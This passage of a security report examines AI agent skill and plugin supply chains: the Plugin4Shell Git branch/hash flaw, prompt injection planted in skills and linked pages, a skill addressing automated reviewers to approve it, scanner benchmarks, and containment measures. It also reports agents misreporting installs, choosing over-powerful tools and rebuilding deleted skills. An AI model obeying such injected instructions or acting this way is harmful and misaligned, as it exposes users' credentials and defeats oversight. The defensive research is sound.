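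Plugins often come from Git, a system that stores successive versions of code. Git identifies each version by a hash, a 40-character string that changes if the files change. Its branches are labels that a repository's owner can move from one version to another. A pin uses the hash because, unlike a branch, it should always lead to the same files.

An owner could give a branch the same name as the pinned version's hash. When the agent requested that hash, Git returned the branch instead, which could contain any code the owner chose. The agent didn't check what it had received, so it reported that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the right version first, but a similar name conflict could then make it install a different one.

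To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to control the plugin's repository, perhaps by stealing a developer's account or taking over an abandoned project, but did not need the marketplace operator's help. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, points out that Claude Code and Codex update plugins by default, so an attacker could replace an installed plugin without the user doing anything.

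Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that the repair takes one line of code. After fetching the files, the agent compares their hash with the pin and stops if the two differ. Each company had to make the repair in its own agent. A marketplace could have helped by accepting plugins only from hosts that forbid such branch names, which in practice means GitHub, but that would not have protected Gemini CLI.

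Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's timeline with the companies' own pages. The exact release date for Codex is less clear, but Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.146.0-alpha.9* (2026) dates a trial version to 25 July, and Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (2026) dates the next release after the fix to 5 August.

| Agent | Fixed version | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
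| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released 16 June; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Released between 25 July and 5 August; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no fix in its change log as of 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product |

OpenAI mentioned the new check in its change log, but Anthropic did not. GitHub wrote in its documentation that changes in branches could not affect pinned plugins. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four companies.

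The Smithery flaw was almost a year older than Plugin4Shell, so AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem is hard to accept. AIR's more important observation is that four competing companies all left out the same check. A company that had bought two of these agents to avoid depending on one supplier would have had the same weakness in both.

### What each remedy stops

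Five remedies are available, and none of them closes all three gaps.

| Remedy | New version | Changed web page | Wrong files installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Yes, if the installer obeys the pin | No | No |
| Checking fingerprints | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copying linked content into the skill | No | For the copied pages | No |
| Reviewing every update | If the reviewer spots the change | No | No |
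| Forbidding outside instructions | No | If something enforces the rule | No |

Users who had pinned a harmless version of the Paperclip clones would not have received the malicious update. Pinning would not have helped against brand-landingpage, because the page that the skill linked to could change even if the skill did not. A pinned skill can also require unpinned software. AIR's skill included an instruction to make sure that the software kit was at its latest version, so a user who had pinned the skill could still have received new code.

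The main drawback of pinning is that security fixes arrive late. If a company updates its pins once a quarter, a fix will wait about 45 days on average, while attackers may need only a day or two to exploit the flaw, as they did with LiteLLM. The company could let urgent fixes through early, but it would need to recognise them. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.179* reproduces the nine notes that came with the repaired version of Claude Code, and the flaw does not appear in any of them. The closest is about loading plugins faster in remote sessions. Someone waiting for a stated reason to update would have kept an older version until AIR's announcement three months later. An attacker can also label a malicious update as an urgent security fix, so a company that relies on labels could let it through early.

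Waiting a few days before accepting any update is a compromise, because it works only if somebody else finds the problem in that time. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases of March, but even a week's wait would not have helped with the Paperclip clones, which stayed up for weeks.

**Checking fingerprints** takes the least effort of the five. A computer can calculate a skill's fingerprint in a fraction of a second, and the user sees nothing unless it fails to match. Some mismatches will be innocent, for instance because a publisher has reorganised a repository, but someone still has to investigate them. The check must cover the whole package, including settings for hooks, not just SKILL.md. It can confirm only that the files are the ones the reviewer approved, so it won't catch mistakes in the original review.

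**Copying linked content into the skill** lets the reviewer read the same text the agent will use. If the marketplace had required this of brand-landingpage, AIR could not have changed the instructions without submitting a new version. Agents load skills in stages, so a long copied manual doesn't have to take up space in the model's input until a task needs it. But copies go out of date, which is a serious problem for a new product whose instructions change every few weeks. The author also has to copy any further pages that the first one tells the agent to follow. Copying doesn't work for content that has to be live, such as a weather forecast or a share price.

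Rescanning the live page is a weaker substitute. Suppose a marketplace checks each linked page once a week at a random time, and an attacker posts harmful instructions for one hour that week. The chance that the check falls within that hour is 1 in 168, or about 0.6%. The page's owner can also show different text to different visitors, so even a check during that hour may miss what agents see.

**Reviewing every update** allows useful changes through, but it takes a lot of work. A company with 40 skills that each change twice a month would need 20 hours a month if each review took 15 minutes. Security fixes would also have to wait for review. Automated review would be faster, but the results of Li and colleagues suggest that it could miss about half of the malicious changes to hooks. Reading only the changed lines also saves time, but the most dangerous change may look trivial. An attacker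 who took over a legitimate skill for Stitch would only need to replace the documentation address, which would look to the reviewer like a corrected link.

Agent programs could reduce this work by asking for approval only when an update adds a hook, which runs commands automatically, or changes what an existing hook does. The request would have to show the command itself, because people who already trust a plugin will probably approve a vague request.

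**Forbidding outside instructions** targets the weakness that AIR exploited. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes untrusted external instructions in its list for skills, according to Trent. A marketplace could reject any skill that tells an agent to obey a web page, but this would also exclude legitimate skills for products that change quickly. An agent's developer could instead tell the model to treat web pages only as information. That rule is hard to enforce for the same reason that prompt injection is hard to prevent. The difference between information and instructions is also small in an installation guide, which is useful only if the agent follows it.

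Controls outside the model are more dependable. A company could let agents install software only from an approved list, whatever a web page recommends. This would have stopped agents from installing a malicious program from AIR's page, but it would have added work each time somebody needed a new package. It would not necessarily have protected the users' email addresses, since an agent can send an address to a website without installing anything.

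## What security scanning of skills can and cannot detect

A marketplace that receives hundreds of new skills a day can't have people read them all, so it relies on scanners, which examine each skill and label it safe, suspicious or malicious. Scanners use four main methods, often in combination, and each detects different evidence.

### Four ways to examine a skill

The oldest method is to compare a skill's files with known malware. VirusTotal does this with more than 70 antivirus engines. A match is strong evidence, because there is no legitimate reason for a skill to contain an infostealer. But many malicious skills contain no malware, only instructions for the user or agent on where to download it, as in ClawHavoc's "Yahoo Finance" skill. Engines are also slow to recognise new malware. In October 2026, VirusTotal described a Mac infostealer that only 6 of 76 engines detected.

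Fixed rules flag suspicious patterns in code and text, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. They are fast, and a reviewer can see exactly why a rule was triggered. However, legitimate skills also install software and handle keys, so the rules can flag them too. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (2026), Churchill reports testing NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, on 53 skills at a small company, using only its fixed rules. The scanner cleared the six skills the company had written, but it flagged a safeguard as a threat and advised against installing 15 other skills, almost all of them official plugins from software vendors.

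A language model can assess whether a skill's steps fit its purpose. Access to a mailbox makes sense for a mail assistant but not for a currency converter. VirusTotal's Code Insight uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read SKILL.md and any scripts, then summarise what the skill does. VirusTotal identified a skill called "Yahoo Finance" as malicious this way. But the model has to read text that the attacker wrote, so the scanner is open to prompt injection. VirusTotal has found a skill with a note telling automated reviewers to approve it.

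The fourth method is to run the skill in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did, and record what it does. If a fake key leaves the container, that is direct evidence that the skill leaks credentials. *MalSkillBench* checked its own test skills in a similar way. It gave the agent a request that matched each skill's advertised purpose and recorded what happened for up to six minutes. Attacks in code left a median of seven matching traces, such as a connection to the expected server. Attacks written as instructions left no such traces, so a second language model had to judge them from the agent's replies.

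A test run can also miss code that waits for a certain date, file or request. When VirusTotal ran a program that the Mac infostealer had downloaded, the program stopped in under a second because it needed files that the infostealer normally creates first.

### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

Another check, which can use both rules and a language model, looks for things a skill does that its description doesn't mention. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes a version with a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files, using credentials and sending data over a network. The tool compares the capabilities declared in the skill's description with those its code and instructions use.

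Unit 42 applied the tool to 49,943 ClawHub skills in early 2026 and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. Of the 163,754 mismatches that the tool classified by cause, it attributed 81.1% to oversights by developers and 18.9% to hostile intent. The hostile share varied widely by type of mismatch. It was 96% for undeclared attempts to manipulate the agent's instructions, 56% for undeclared use of credentials and 10% for undeclared file access.

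Combinations of actions are more informative than single actions. Many skills read files and many send data, but a skill that reads a file, encodes it and sends it out without declaring any of this deserves a closer look. The tool found such multi-step patterns in 2,490 skills, or 5.0% of the total. That is about five times the share that *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed as malicious on ClawHub in April, so most of the 2,490 are probably harmless. Unit 42 calls them candidates for review and acknowledges that an attacker who knew the method could write a description to mislead the tool.

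### ClawHub's screening

After the February campaigns, ClawHub began to block downloads of skills that VirusTotal or its own ClawScan flagged as malicious. By April it had four layers of screening, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026):

- Fixed rules searched the code for dangerous patterns.
- A separate set of rules searched SKILL.md for five types of prompt injection.
- A language model assessed the skill's metadata, declared permissions and SKILL.md.
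- VirusTotal checked mainly for known malware.

None of the layers on this list involved running the skill with bait credentials.

On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. Unit 42 reports that this includes running NVIDIA's analysis tool, SkillSpector, on every skill and documenting what each skill does. ClawHub therefore now screens skills with VirusTotal, ClawScan and SkillSpector.

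These tools seldom agree. OpenClaw's *ClawHub Security Signals* compares three of ClawHub's scanners and finds that 81.9% of the flagged skills had been flagged by only one of them. All three had flagged 0.69% of skills. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 entries with a final verdict of malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged only 14. But SkillSpector had flagged about three-quarters of the 25,504 entries labelled suspicious. It mainly warns about risky behaviour, so it can flag a skill that contains no malware and miss one that does.

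### The five skills that Unit 42 found

Unit 42 found its five unblocked skills between February and May 2026, while VirusTotal and ClawScan were ClawHub's main defences.

Two of the skills claimed to help users of TradingView, a site for financial charts, but installed an infostealer. Their publisher uploaded them on 17 May with the same kind of false prerequisite that ClawHavoc had used in more than 300 skills. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. The trick still worked with a new server and a different infostealer, although Tencent had judged a month earlier that the new screening could block attacks like ClawHavoc.

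Another skill, omnicogg, contained a file too large for many scanners to process. It delivered malware from a server researchers had known about since the February campaigns. The software company JFrog had publicly reported the skill in March, yet in mid-May VirusTotal still rated it clean and anyone could download it. The remaining two skills, money-radar and letssendit, contained no malware to detect.

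The scanners missed these skills for different reasons. With a larger file limit, they might have caught omnicogg, but they would still have missed the misleading financial advice. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so its five discoveries can't be used to calculate a miss rate. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

### Malicious instructions in plain sight

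VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on a much larger set of 35,878 skills submitted to VirusTotal. It classified 6,637 of them, or 18.5%, as malicious. This is a poor estimate of the share of marketplace skills that are malicious, because people often submit files they already suspect.

About 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code. Their harmful part was an instruction in ordinary language, which an antivirus engine or a rule that searches only scripts would miss. In 90 skills (1.4%), the author had also hidden the instruction so that an agent would read it but a person looking at the page probably wouldn't. VirusTotal calls this count a minimum, though some of the 90 were demonstrations with harmless instructions.

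In most of the other malicious skills, the harmful instruction or code was visible to anyone who opened the files, although it might have looked routine. A scanner can remove common disguises before it examines the text. Deciding whether a visible instruction is harmful is much harder, because "upload the report for validation" could be theft in one skill and the legitimate purpose of another.

### The MalSkillBench results

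The researchers behind *MalSkillBench* tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They had generated 3,214 of the malicious skills with a language model, collected 703 from ClawHub, and taken 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags. These are six of the 12 scanner configurations they tested:

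| Scanner | Main method | Precision | Recall | Benign skills flagged (of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many engines | 99.5% | 21.6% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 93.2% | 28.7% | 82 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 84.6% | 86.6% | 620 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | Rules and language model | 80.5% | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (LLM) | Rules and language model | 71.4% | 92.7% | 1,465 |
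| Skill Security Scan | Fixed rules | 28.5% | 8.7% | 858 |

Sentry's full scanner had the best overall score and Skill Security Scan the worst. Half of the test skills were malicious, so flagging skills at random would have given a precision of about 50%, compared with Skill Security Scan's 28.5%.

Sentry and Cisco also offer rules-only versions, which help isolate the effect of the language model. Adding a model raised Sentry's recall from 28.7% to 98.4%, but also raised the number of benign skills it flagged from 548 to 937. Cisco's recall rose from 35.6% to 92.7%, and its false alarms nearly quadrupled. High recall alone does not show that a scanner is useful, since Attention Tracker, a tool for detecting prompt injection, found every malicious skill in the test by flagging every skill.

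Most scanners were worse at detecting malicious instructions than malicious code. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those with malicious instructions. It caught only 35.8% of skills that contained instructions to give biased or false information. Such a skill may never open a suspicious file or contact an unknown server, and legitimate skills also contain instructions about what the agent should say.

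VirusTotal probably raises false alarms more often than the four in this sample suggest. The benign skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub and had already passed the marketplace's screening, which included VirusTotal, so the sample could not have included skills that VirusTotal had wrongly blocked.

The scanners' ranking changed when the researchers considered only the 703 real skills. VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 86.6% to 74.0%. Two accounts had published 81% of the real skills, and most used a false prerequisite to deliver malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. *MalSkillBench* therefore warns against judging scanners on real samples alone, because these mostly test whether a scanner can recognise a few campaigns.

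The generated skills, by contrast, cover 108 combinations of attack and hiding place in roughly equal numbers, although real attackers have no reason to spread their efforts so evenly. The results on real skills may also overstate how well VirusTotal detects malicious skills, because antivirus companies had known about the largest campaigns for some time before the test. These results do not show how many of the skills VirusTotal would have caught on the day of publication.

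*SKILLLITE* presents a newer scanner that uses rules to find suspicious behaviour in a skill and a small language model to judge whether the skill's purpose explains it. On a scale that combines precision and recall, the scanner scored 0.905 on *MalSkillBench*, compared with 0.886 for Sentry. Its score fell to 0.807 on a benchmark of real marketplace skills whose malicious behaviour researchers had confirmed. It took about 27 seconds per skill on *MalSkillBench*, so one machine would need roughly a month to scan 100,000 skills.

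### How many flags hold up

Marketplaces' own scanners flag far more skills than researchers have confirmed as malicious. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) reports that scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Differences between scanners explain much of this variation. When the researchers compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh, 8,402 skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

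The researchers suspected that many flags were mistakes caused by examining skills in isolation. A skill that asks for a database password looks less worrying if it belongs to a database project whose documentation explains why it needs one. To test this, they randomly sampled 3,000 of the 8,153 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model scanner had flagged, and could download the surrounding project for 2,887 of them. A language model then compared each skill with the project's documentation and parts of its code.

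Only 15 of the 2,887 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two researchers also inspected 18 projects by hand and judged all 18 benign. This supports the conclusion that most flags were false, but 18 projects are too few to confirm the 0.52% figure. If 15% of the flagged projects had been malicious, a random sample of 18 would still have contained none about 5% of the time.

The 15 cases also provide little evidence about ClawHub, which had the highest share of flagged skills. The researchers excluded its skills from this part of the study because ClawHub hosts them without a surrounding GitHub project. Attackers can also fake the context. The Paperclip clones came with a copy of the real project's entire source code, so their skills would have matched it well. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and present context as a way to decide which flags need attention first.

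### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 300 of a marketplace's 100,000 skills are malicious, about the share that ESET found, and a scanner catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest skills. It would flag 270 malicious skills and 4,985 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 270 | 30 | 300 |
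| Honest | 4,985 | 94,715 | 99,700 |
| Total | 5,255 | 94,745 | 100,000 |

Only 270 of the 5,255 flags are correct, or about one in 19. The scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags only 5% of benign ones, but benign skills are so much more common that most flags are false alarms.

*MalSkillBench* reports 80.5% precision for Sentry, but on a test in which half the skills were malicious. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, Sentry would find 295 of the 300 malicious skills on this marketplace but wrongly flag about 23,400 benign ones, so only one flag in 80 would be correct.

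**Blocking** every flagged skill would remove about 18 legitimate skills for each malicious one. The marketplace could instead block only when the evidence is very strong. If this stricter setting caught half of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the legitimate ones, it would block 150 malicious skills and about 50 legitimate ones. The other 150 malicious skills would remain available unless another check caught them. This tradeoff is a reason to block files that match known malware and treat weaker evidence differently.

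Warning labels let users decide for themselves, but frequent false alarms teach people to ignore them. If one flag in 19 is correct, a user who installs ten flagged skills at random has a nearly 60% chance of getting no malicious ones. A user who has that experience might reasonably conclude that the warnings are useless. A label such as "this skill sends files to an outside server" would be more helpful than "suspicious", because the user can judge whether the skill needs to do that.

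A label of "safe" can mislead too. In the example, about one in 3,200 unflagged skills is malicious, compared with one in 333 of all skills before the scan. But attackers can test a skill against a public scanner before they publish it, so the real risk after a pass may be higher.

Reviewing all 5,255 flagged skills by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take one person about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work. A context check that dismissed 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct flags would leave 492 skills, about half of them malicious, and cut the review to roughly 123 hours. But it would also discard 27 malicious skills that the scanner had caught. The check would be cheap, since Holzbauer and colleagues spent about $24 on 3,000 skills.

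### When everyone relies on the same scanner

A shared scanner can spare thousands of users from checking skills themselves, but it also exposes them all to whatever it misses. If several marketplaces use the same scanner, an attacker who finds a way past it can publish the same malicious skill on all of them.

Using several scanners helps if they miss different things. If three scanners each missed 10% of malicious skills independently, all three would miss only one in 1,000. Real scanners are less independent because they examine the same files. Constantin notes that the scanners AIR tested looked only at the skill's package, so none could detect AIR's later change to an outside page. ThreatRoundup reported that one TrojanPony skill passed all three of its audits. Holzbauer and colleagues found low agreement between scanners, but most of the disagreements were probably about legitimate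 skills, so they are weak evidence that scanners miss different malicious ones.

Using more scanners produces more false alarms. If three scanners each wrongly flag 5% of harmless skills, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will flag about 14% of those skills. A marketplace could avoid almost all of these mistakes by blocking a skill only when all three scanners flag it, but a malicious skill would then get through if just one scanner missed it.

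A shared scanner can also be a single point of failure. In April, VirusTotal described an experimental plugin for the Hermes agent that checks files against VirusTotal's records as the agent works. If VirusTotal is unreachable, the agent continues without the check by default. Stopping would be safer, but a VirusTotal outage could then halt every agent using the plugin.

Sending a skill's files to a shared scanner can also expose any private company instructions they contain. A similar plugin for OpenClaw therefore sends only the fingerprints of instruction files by default. This keeps the text private, but VirusTotal can then identify only files already in its database.

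Attackers can also take over the scanner, as they did with Trivy before the LiteLLM compromise. Scanning skills on a separate machine, without access to publishing credentials, would leave an attacker much less to steal.

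## Limiting the damage from one compromised gateway or skill

Defences against a compromised gateway or skill can make compromises rarer, limit what each one can reach, or speed up recovery. Scanning and patching mainly make compromises rarer. Limiting reach and recovering quickly matter most when many agents share a component, because prevention does not reduce the damage from a breach that eventually succeeds. The people who depend on a shared component also seldom control it. For example, Drift's customers could not secure Salesloft's GitHub account, but they could limit what Drift's token could read and prepare to revoke it quickly.

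In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom took a similar position in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Until security practices mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice and recommended that a person review and approve what an agent does. An agent that reads a company's mail or pays its bills already goes beyond the tasks the agencies recommend, so its owner needs ways to contain a compromise.

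### Separate gateways

A firm can run a separate gateway for each group of agents or people that has no reason to trust the others. Each gateway needs its own machine, administrator login and credentials. An attacker who breaks into the customer-support gateway then finds no keys for the finance team's agents.

The six agencies recommend this kind of separation and illustrate the need for it with a hypothetical case. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool used by an agent that handles support tickets. The agent checked the tool's permissions only at start-up, so the attacker can manage customers' accounts. Because nothing separates this agent from the others, the attacker then moves on to the agents for billing and refunds.

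Separate gateways remain open to shared flaws, and they help little if agents behind different gateways act on one another's messages without checking them.

### Credentials limited to a task

A credential can be limited in more ways than by account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels of control. Suppose an agent has to email an invoice to one customer:

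- It can see the mail tool but not the payment tool.
- It can send mail only at the step that requires it.
- It can send only this invoice, and only to this customer.
- A search for the customer's address returns that address, not the whole contact list.
- If it hands part of the job to another agent, that agent gets only the access its part needs.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a system that chooses permissions before each task starts. The test used a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Each permission had a risk weight from 1 to 3, and the weights totalled 31. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of this total. Adding a small language model that predicted which permissions each task needed from its description raised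 the reduction to 84.4%.

The 84.4% includes permissions that the system should have granted. Of the 100 test tasks, 23 lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a company should use the system to block access only if fewer than 10% of tasks lost a needed permission, and no version met that standard. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld needed permissions in 11% of tasks but left nearly twice as much unnecessary access as the small model at comparable settings.

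An attacker who can alter the task description can also get extra permissions, because the small model doesn't verify the description. Noyan included fixed rules against risky combinations, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites, as a backup. When Noyan removed the small model, the rules cut three departments' weighted permissions by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks.

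Limits on what an agent can do have to come from outside the model, because agents can't be relied on to limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

### Sealed environments and outbound limits

A sandbox limits a skill to the files and connections its owner has chosen. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes a skill that researchers at Cato Networks built in December 2025. It posed as a GIF converter but downloaded ransomware, which encrypted the user's files while the agent received normal-looking results. In a sandbox with one image and no internet connection, the skill could not have downloaded the ransomware or reached the user's other files.

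Whether a skill runs in a sandbox depends on the agent program. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in isolation through Anthropic's API but with the user's full access in Claude Code, which now also offers isolation modes. Some skills, such as one that edits documents throughout a project, can't work in a tight sandbox. Skills don't have to declare the access they need in a way that agents enforce, so the owner may have to find out by trial and error.

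The sandbox has to cover the agent as well as a skill's scripts, because the agent carries out the skill's written instructions with its own tools. An attacker who controls the gateway must also be unable to switch the sandbox off. CVE-2026-25253 let attackers do this in OpenClaw.

Running code in a container does not necessarily isolate it well. In the agent-building product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, users' code ran in a container with unrestricted outbound connections and access to sensitive resources on the host. They also found certificates and the addresses of internal services there, which could have helped an attacker go further.

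Outbound limits control where an agent may send data. VirusTotal recommends blocking every connection except those on an approved list. This would have stopped the Paperclip clones from sending credentials to the attacker's server. It would not have stopped the email skill that sent the attacker blind copies, because a mail agent needs to reach the mail service. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a related defence, a list of approved domains and packages, blocked fewer than half of the forged tool calls.

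Outbound limits work best when the network enforces them, because the agent's own records can miss a theft. Li and colleagues describe a test by the security company Mitiga in which a skill sent a developer's entire codebase to an outside server after four user interactions, and the audit log was empty afterwards.

### Approved skills and routing alerts

A firm can stop its agents from installing skills directly from public marketplaces and keep a private list of reviewed skills, each pinned to one version. The six agencies recommend a similar list for tools, with regular checks that the approved versions are still safe.

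An approved list is especially useful against renamed copies. ClawHub removed a fake version of its command-line tool on 3 February 2026, but Snyk found a renamed variant still active with nearly 100 installations. A list of banned names would have missed the variant, but an approved list would have excluded it even if nobody knew it existed.

Approved skills can still lead to unapproved content. Li and colleagues cite AIR's count, in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, about one in eight, referred to an outside source of instructions that might change. An approved item can also do more than its reviewers realise. Eykholt and colleagues' bug-fixing agent could run only commands on an approved list, but at least two of these could run other commands through little-known features. The private list is also a small marketplace, and anyone who takes control of it can send a skill to every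 agent in the firm.

Routing alerts warn a firm when its agents start sending requests to a different model gateway. Monitoring software stores the gateway's expected address and compares it with the one in use. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that shows why such alerts are useful. A setting in a code project could send the agent's model requests, along with the user's login token, to an attacker's server before the user received any warning.

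An alert after the first request would have come too late to protect the token, but the owner could then have cancelled it. It would be safer to make these settings read-only, so that a user must confirm any change. Neither method detects an attacker who has taken over the gateway at its usual address, or a router that begins passing traffic to a dishonest router. Attested routers address those problems better.

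### A firm with 500 agents

Suppose a firm has 500 agents behind one gateway, and each agent has its own mail, code and payment accounts. The gateway stores a permanent credential for every account, so one breach exposes all 1,500. If the firm divides the agents equally among five gateways that share no credentials, one breach exposes 300.

The firm then replaces the permanent credentials with ones that work only during a task. At any moment, out of every 100 agents, 50 need only mail, 40 need only code, and 10 need both mail and payments. A breach at one of the five gateways now exposes 110 accounts.

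| Arrangement | Mail | Code | Payments | Total accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gateway, permanent credentials | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| One gateway, task-limited credentials | 300 | 200 | 50 | 550 |
| Five gateways, permanent credentials | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Five gateways, only payments task-limited | 100 | 100 | 10 | 210 |
| Five gateways, task-limited credentials | 60 | 40 | 10 | 110 |

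An attacker who stays in the gateway will see more credentials as tasks change, and could eventually use all 300 accounts behind it, though each credential would soon expire. The numbers also apply only if the agents use separate accounts. If all 500 agents paid from one company account, an attacker who breached any of the five gateways could reach it.

The short-lived credentials also need an issuer. If the issuer grants whatever a gateway requests, an attacker who has compromised the gateway can request everything, so the issuer must check each request against a task that another system has assigned. One issuer for all five gateways would be a new single point of exposure for all 1,500 accounts, but it should be easier to protect than a gateway because it doesn't have to read strangers' emails or run skills.

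The extra gateways add little work. With three model providers, the firm would have 15 provider keys to manage instead of three. If each gateway needs one hour-long update a week, the four extra gateways would add four hours of work a week. Staff would also have to combine five sets of logs.

Task-limited credentials could take much more staff time. If each agent does four tasks a day, software can automatically issue the roughly 2,200 credentials needed for 2,000 tasks. But if 23% of tasks lack a permission they need, as in Noyan's test, staff have to handle 460 cases a day. At two minutes each, that takes about 15 hours, or the work of two full-time staff. A firm with repetitive tasks could probably reduce this by writing fixed permissions for the most common ones.

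Limiting only the payment credentials takes less staff time. With five gateways, a breach would expose 210 accounts, but only ten of them for payments. At the same error rate, staff would have to fix 46 tasks a day, which would take about an hour and a half. For most firms, this option would be a sensible place to start.

### Revocation and recovery

Removing a skill from a marketplace prevents new installations but leaves existing ones in place. Li and colleagues explain that users copy a skill's folder onto their machines, and the skill standard provides no way to notify those machines when a marketplace withdraws the skill. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that after the Paperclip clones were removed, users still had to delete their installed copies by hand.

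Deleting the folder may not be enough either. VirusTotal found a skill called evilweather that displayed the weather and then tried to add the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for logging in to the machine. If the machine accepts remote logins, the attacker can return after the skill is deleted. The connection that better-polymarket opened could also stay open after the agent had finished its task.

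Instructions planted in an agent's memory are harder to notice because they need no running program. ThreatDown, which sells protection against such attacks, recommends in *Weaponizing autonomy* that memory files be inspected whenever an agent behaves suspiciously. VirusTotal advises owners to make files of standing instructions read-only by default and review changes to them as carefully as changes to code. Li and colleagues point out that software can already detect unauthorised changes by comparing fingerprints of these files. An agent still has to save ordinary notes, so its owner would need to store those separately from the protected instructions.

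An agent could rebuild a deleted skill from traces in its files or past conversations. In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) simulated 88 such cases with dummy data. Without a defence, the skill came back in all 88, for example as a new file or a registered tool. The researchers had designed the cases to make this possible, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in practice.

Their defence first deletes traces of the skill from several kinds of storage. It then tracks anything the agent derives from the remaining traces and can block attempts to save it permanently or make it usable. This reduced the number of restored skills from 88 to 10. In a separate test on 128 legitimate tasks that resembled restoring a skill, agents completed 84.4% without a defence and 74.2% with this one. With a stricter combination of defences they completed only 18.8%, so a firm that tried to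 erase every trace could leave its agents unable to do most such work.

Stolen credentials need separate treatment, since patching a gateway does not cancel them. The order of the work also matters, because an attacker who still has access can steal the replacements, as may have happened to Aqua after the first Trivy breach. A safer sequence is:

1. Disconnect the affected machine or gateway, but keep its logs.
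2. Cancel every credential it could reach at the service that issued it.
3. Rebuild it from a copy made before the compromise, without the malicious skill.
4. Give new credentials only to the rebuilt system.

The six agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions so that owners can return an agent to a known good state. This works only if the owner knows when the compromise began, because a later backup may contain the attacker's changes.

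Zenity Labs advises owners to treat an agent and its machine as compromised if the malicious Paperclip program ran. If they know only that someone installed or used the skill, they should investigate, and replace the credentials unless they can rule out that the program ran. Records of outbound connections help establish whether it ran, because the program contacted a known server.

Recovery is also faster when a breach exposes fewer credentials. If replacing a permanent credential takes three minutes, the firm with one gateway needs 75 hours of staff time to replace all 1,500. If the credentials were split evenly across five gateways, replacing those exposed by a breach at one gateway would take 15 hours.

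### When a centre is worth the risk

Central control can speed up much of this work. An operator can patch one gateway for 500 agents, whereas each separate OpenClaw installation depended on its own administrator to patch it. Investigators can use a single log to follow an attacker from agent to agent. A central operator can also employ specialists who practise recovery.

Marketplaces have used their ability to withdraw malicious skills centrally. Operators removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported, and OpenClaw deleted all five that Unit 42 found on ClawHub. If the same skills had spread through private messages, nobody could have withdrawn them from everyone. However, the two marketplaces in Liu and colleagues' study mainly index public code repositories, so removing a listing there does not by itself delete the original files.

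Faster recovery can compensate for a larger blast radius. Suppose a central gateway for 500 agents has a 2% chance of a breach each year and its staff recover in one day. If each agent had its own gateway, each gateway might have only a 1% chance of a breach, but its owner might take ten days to recover. The expected loss is 10 agent-days a year with the central gateway (500 × 0.02 × 1) and 50 with separate ones (500 × 0.01 × 10), even though a breach is twice as likely to affect any given agent under the central gateway.

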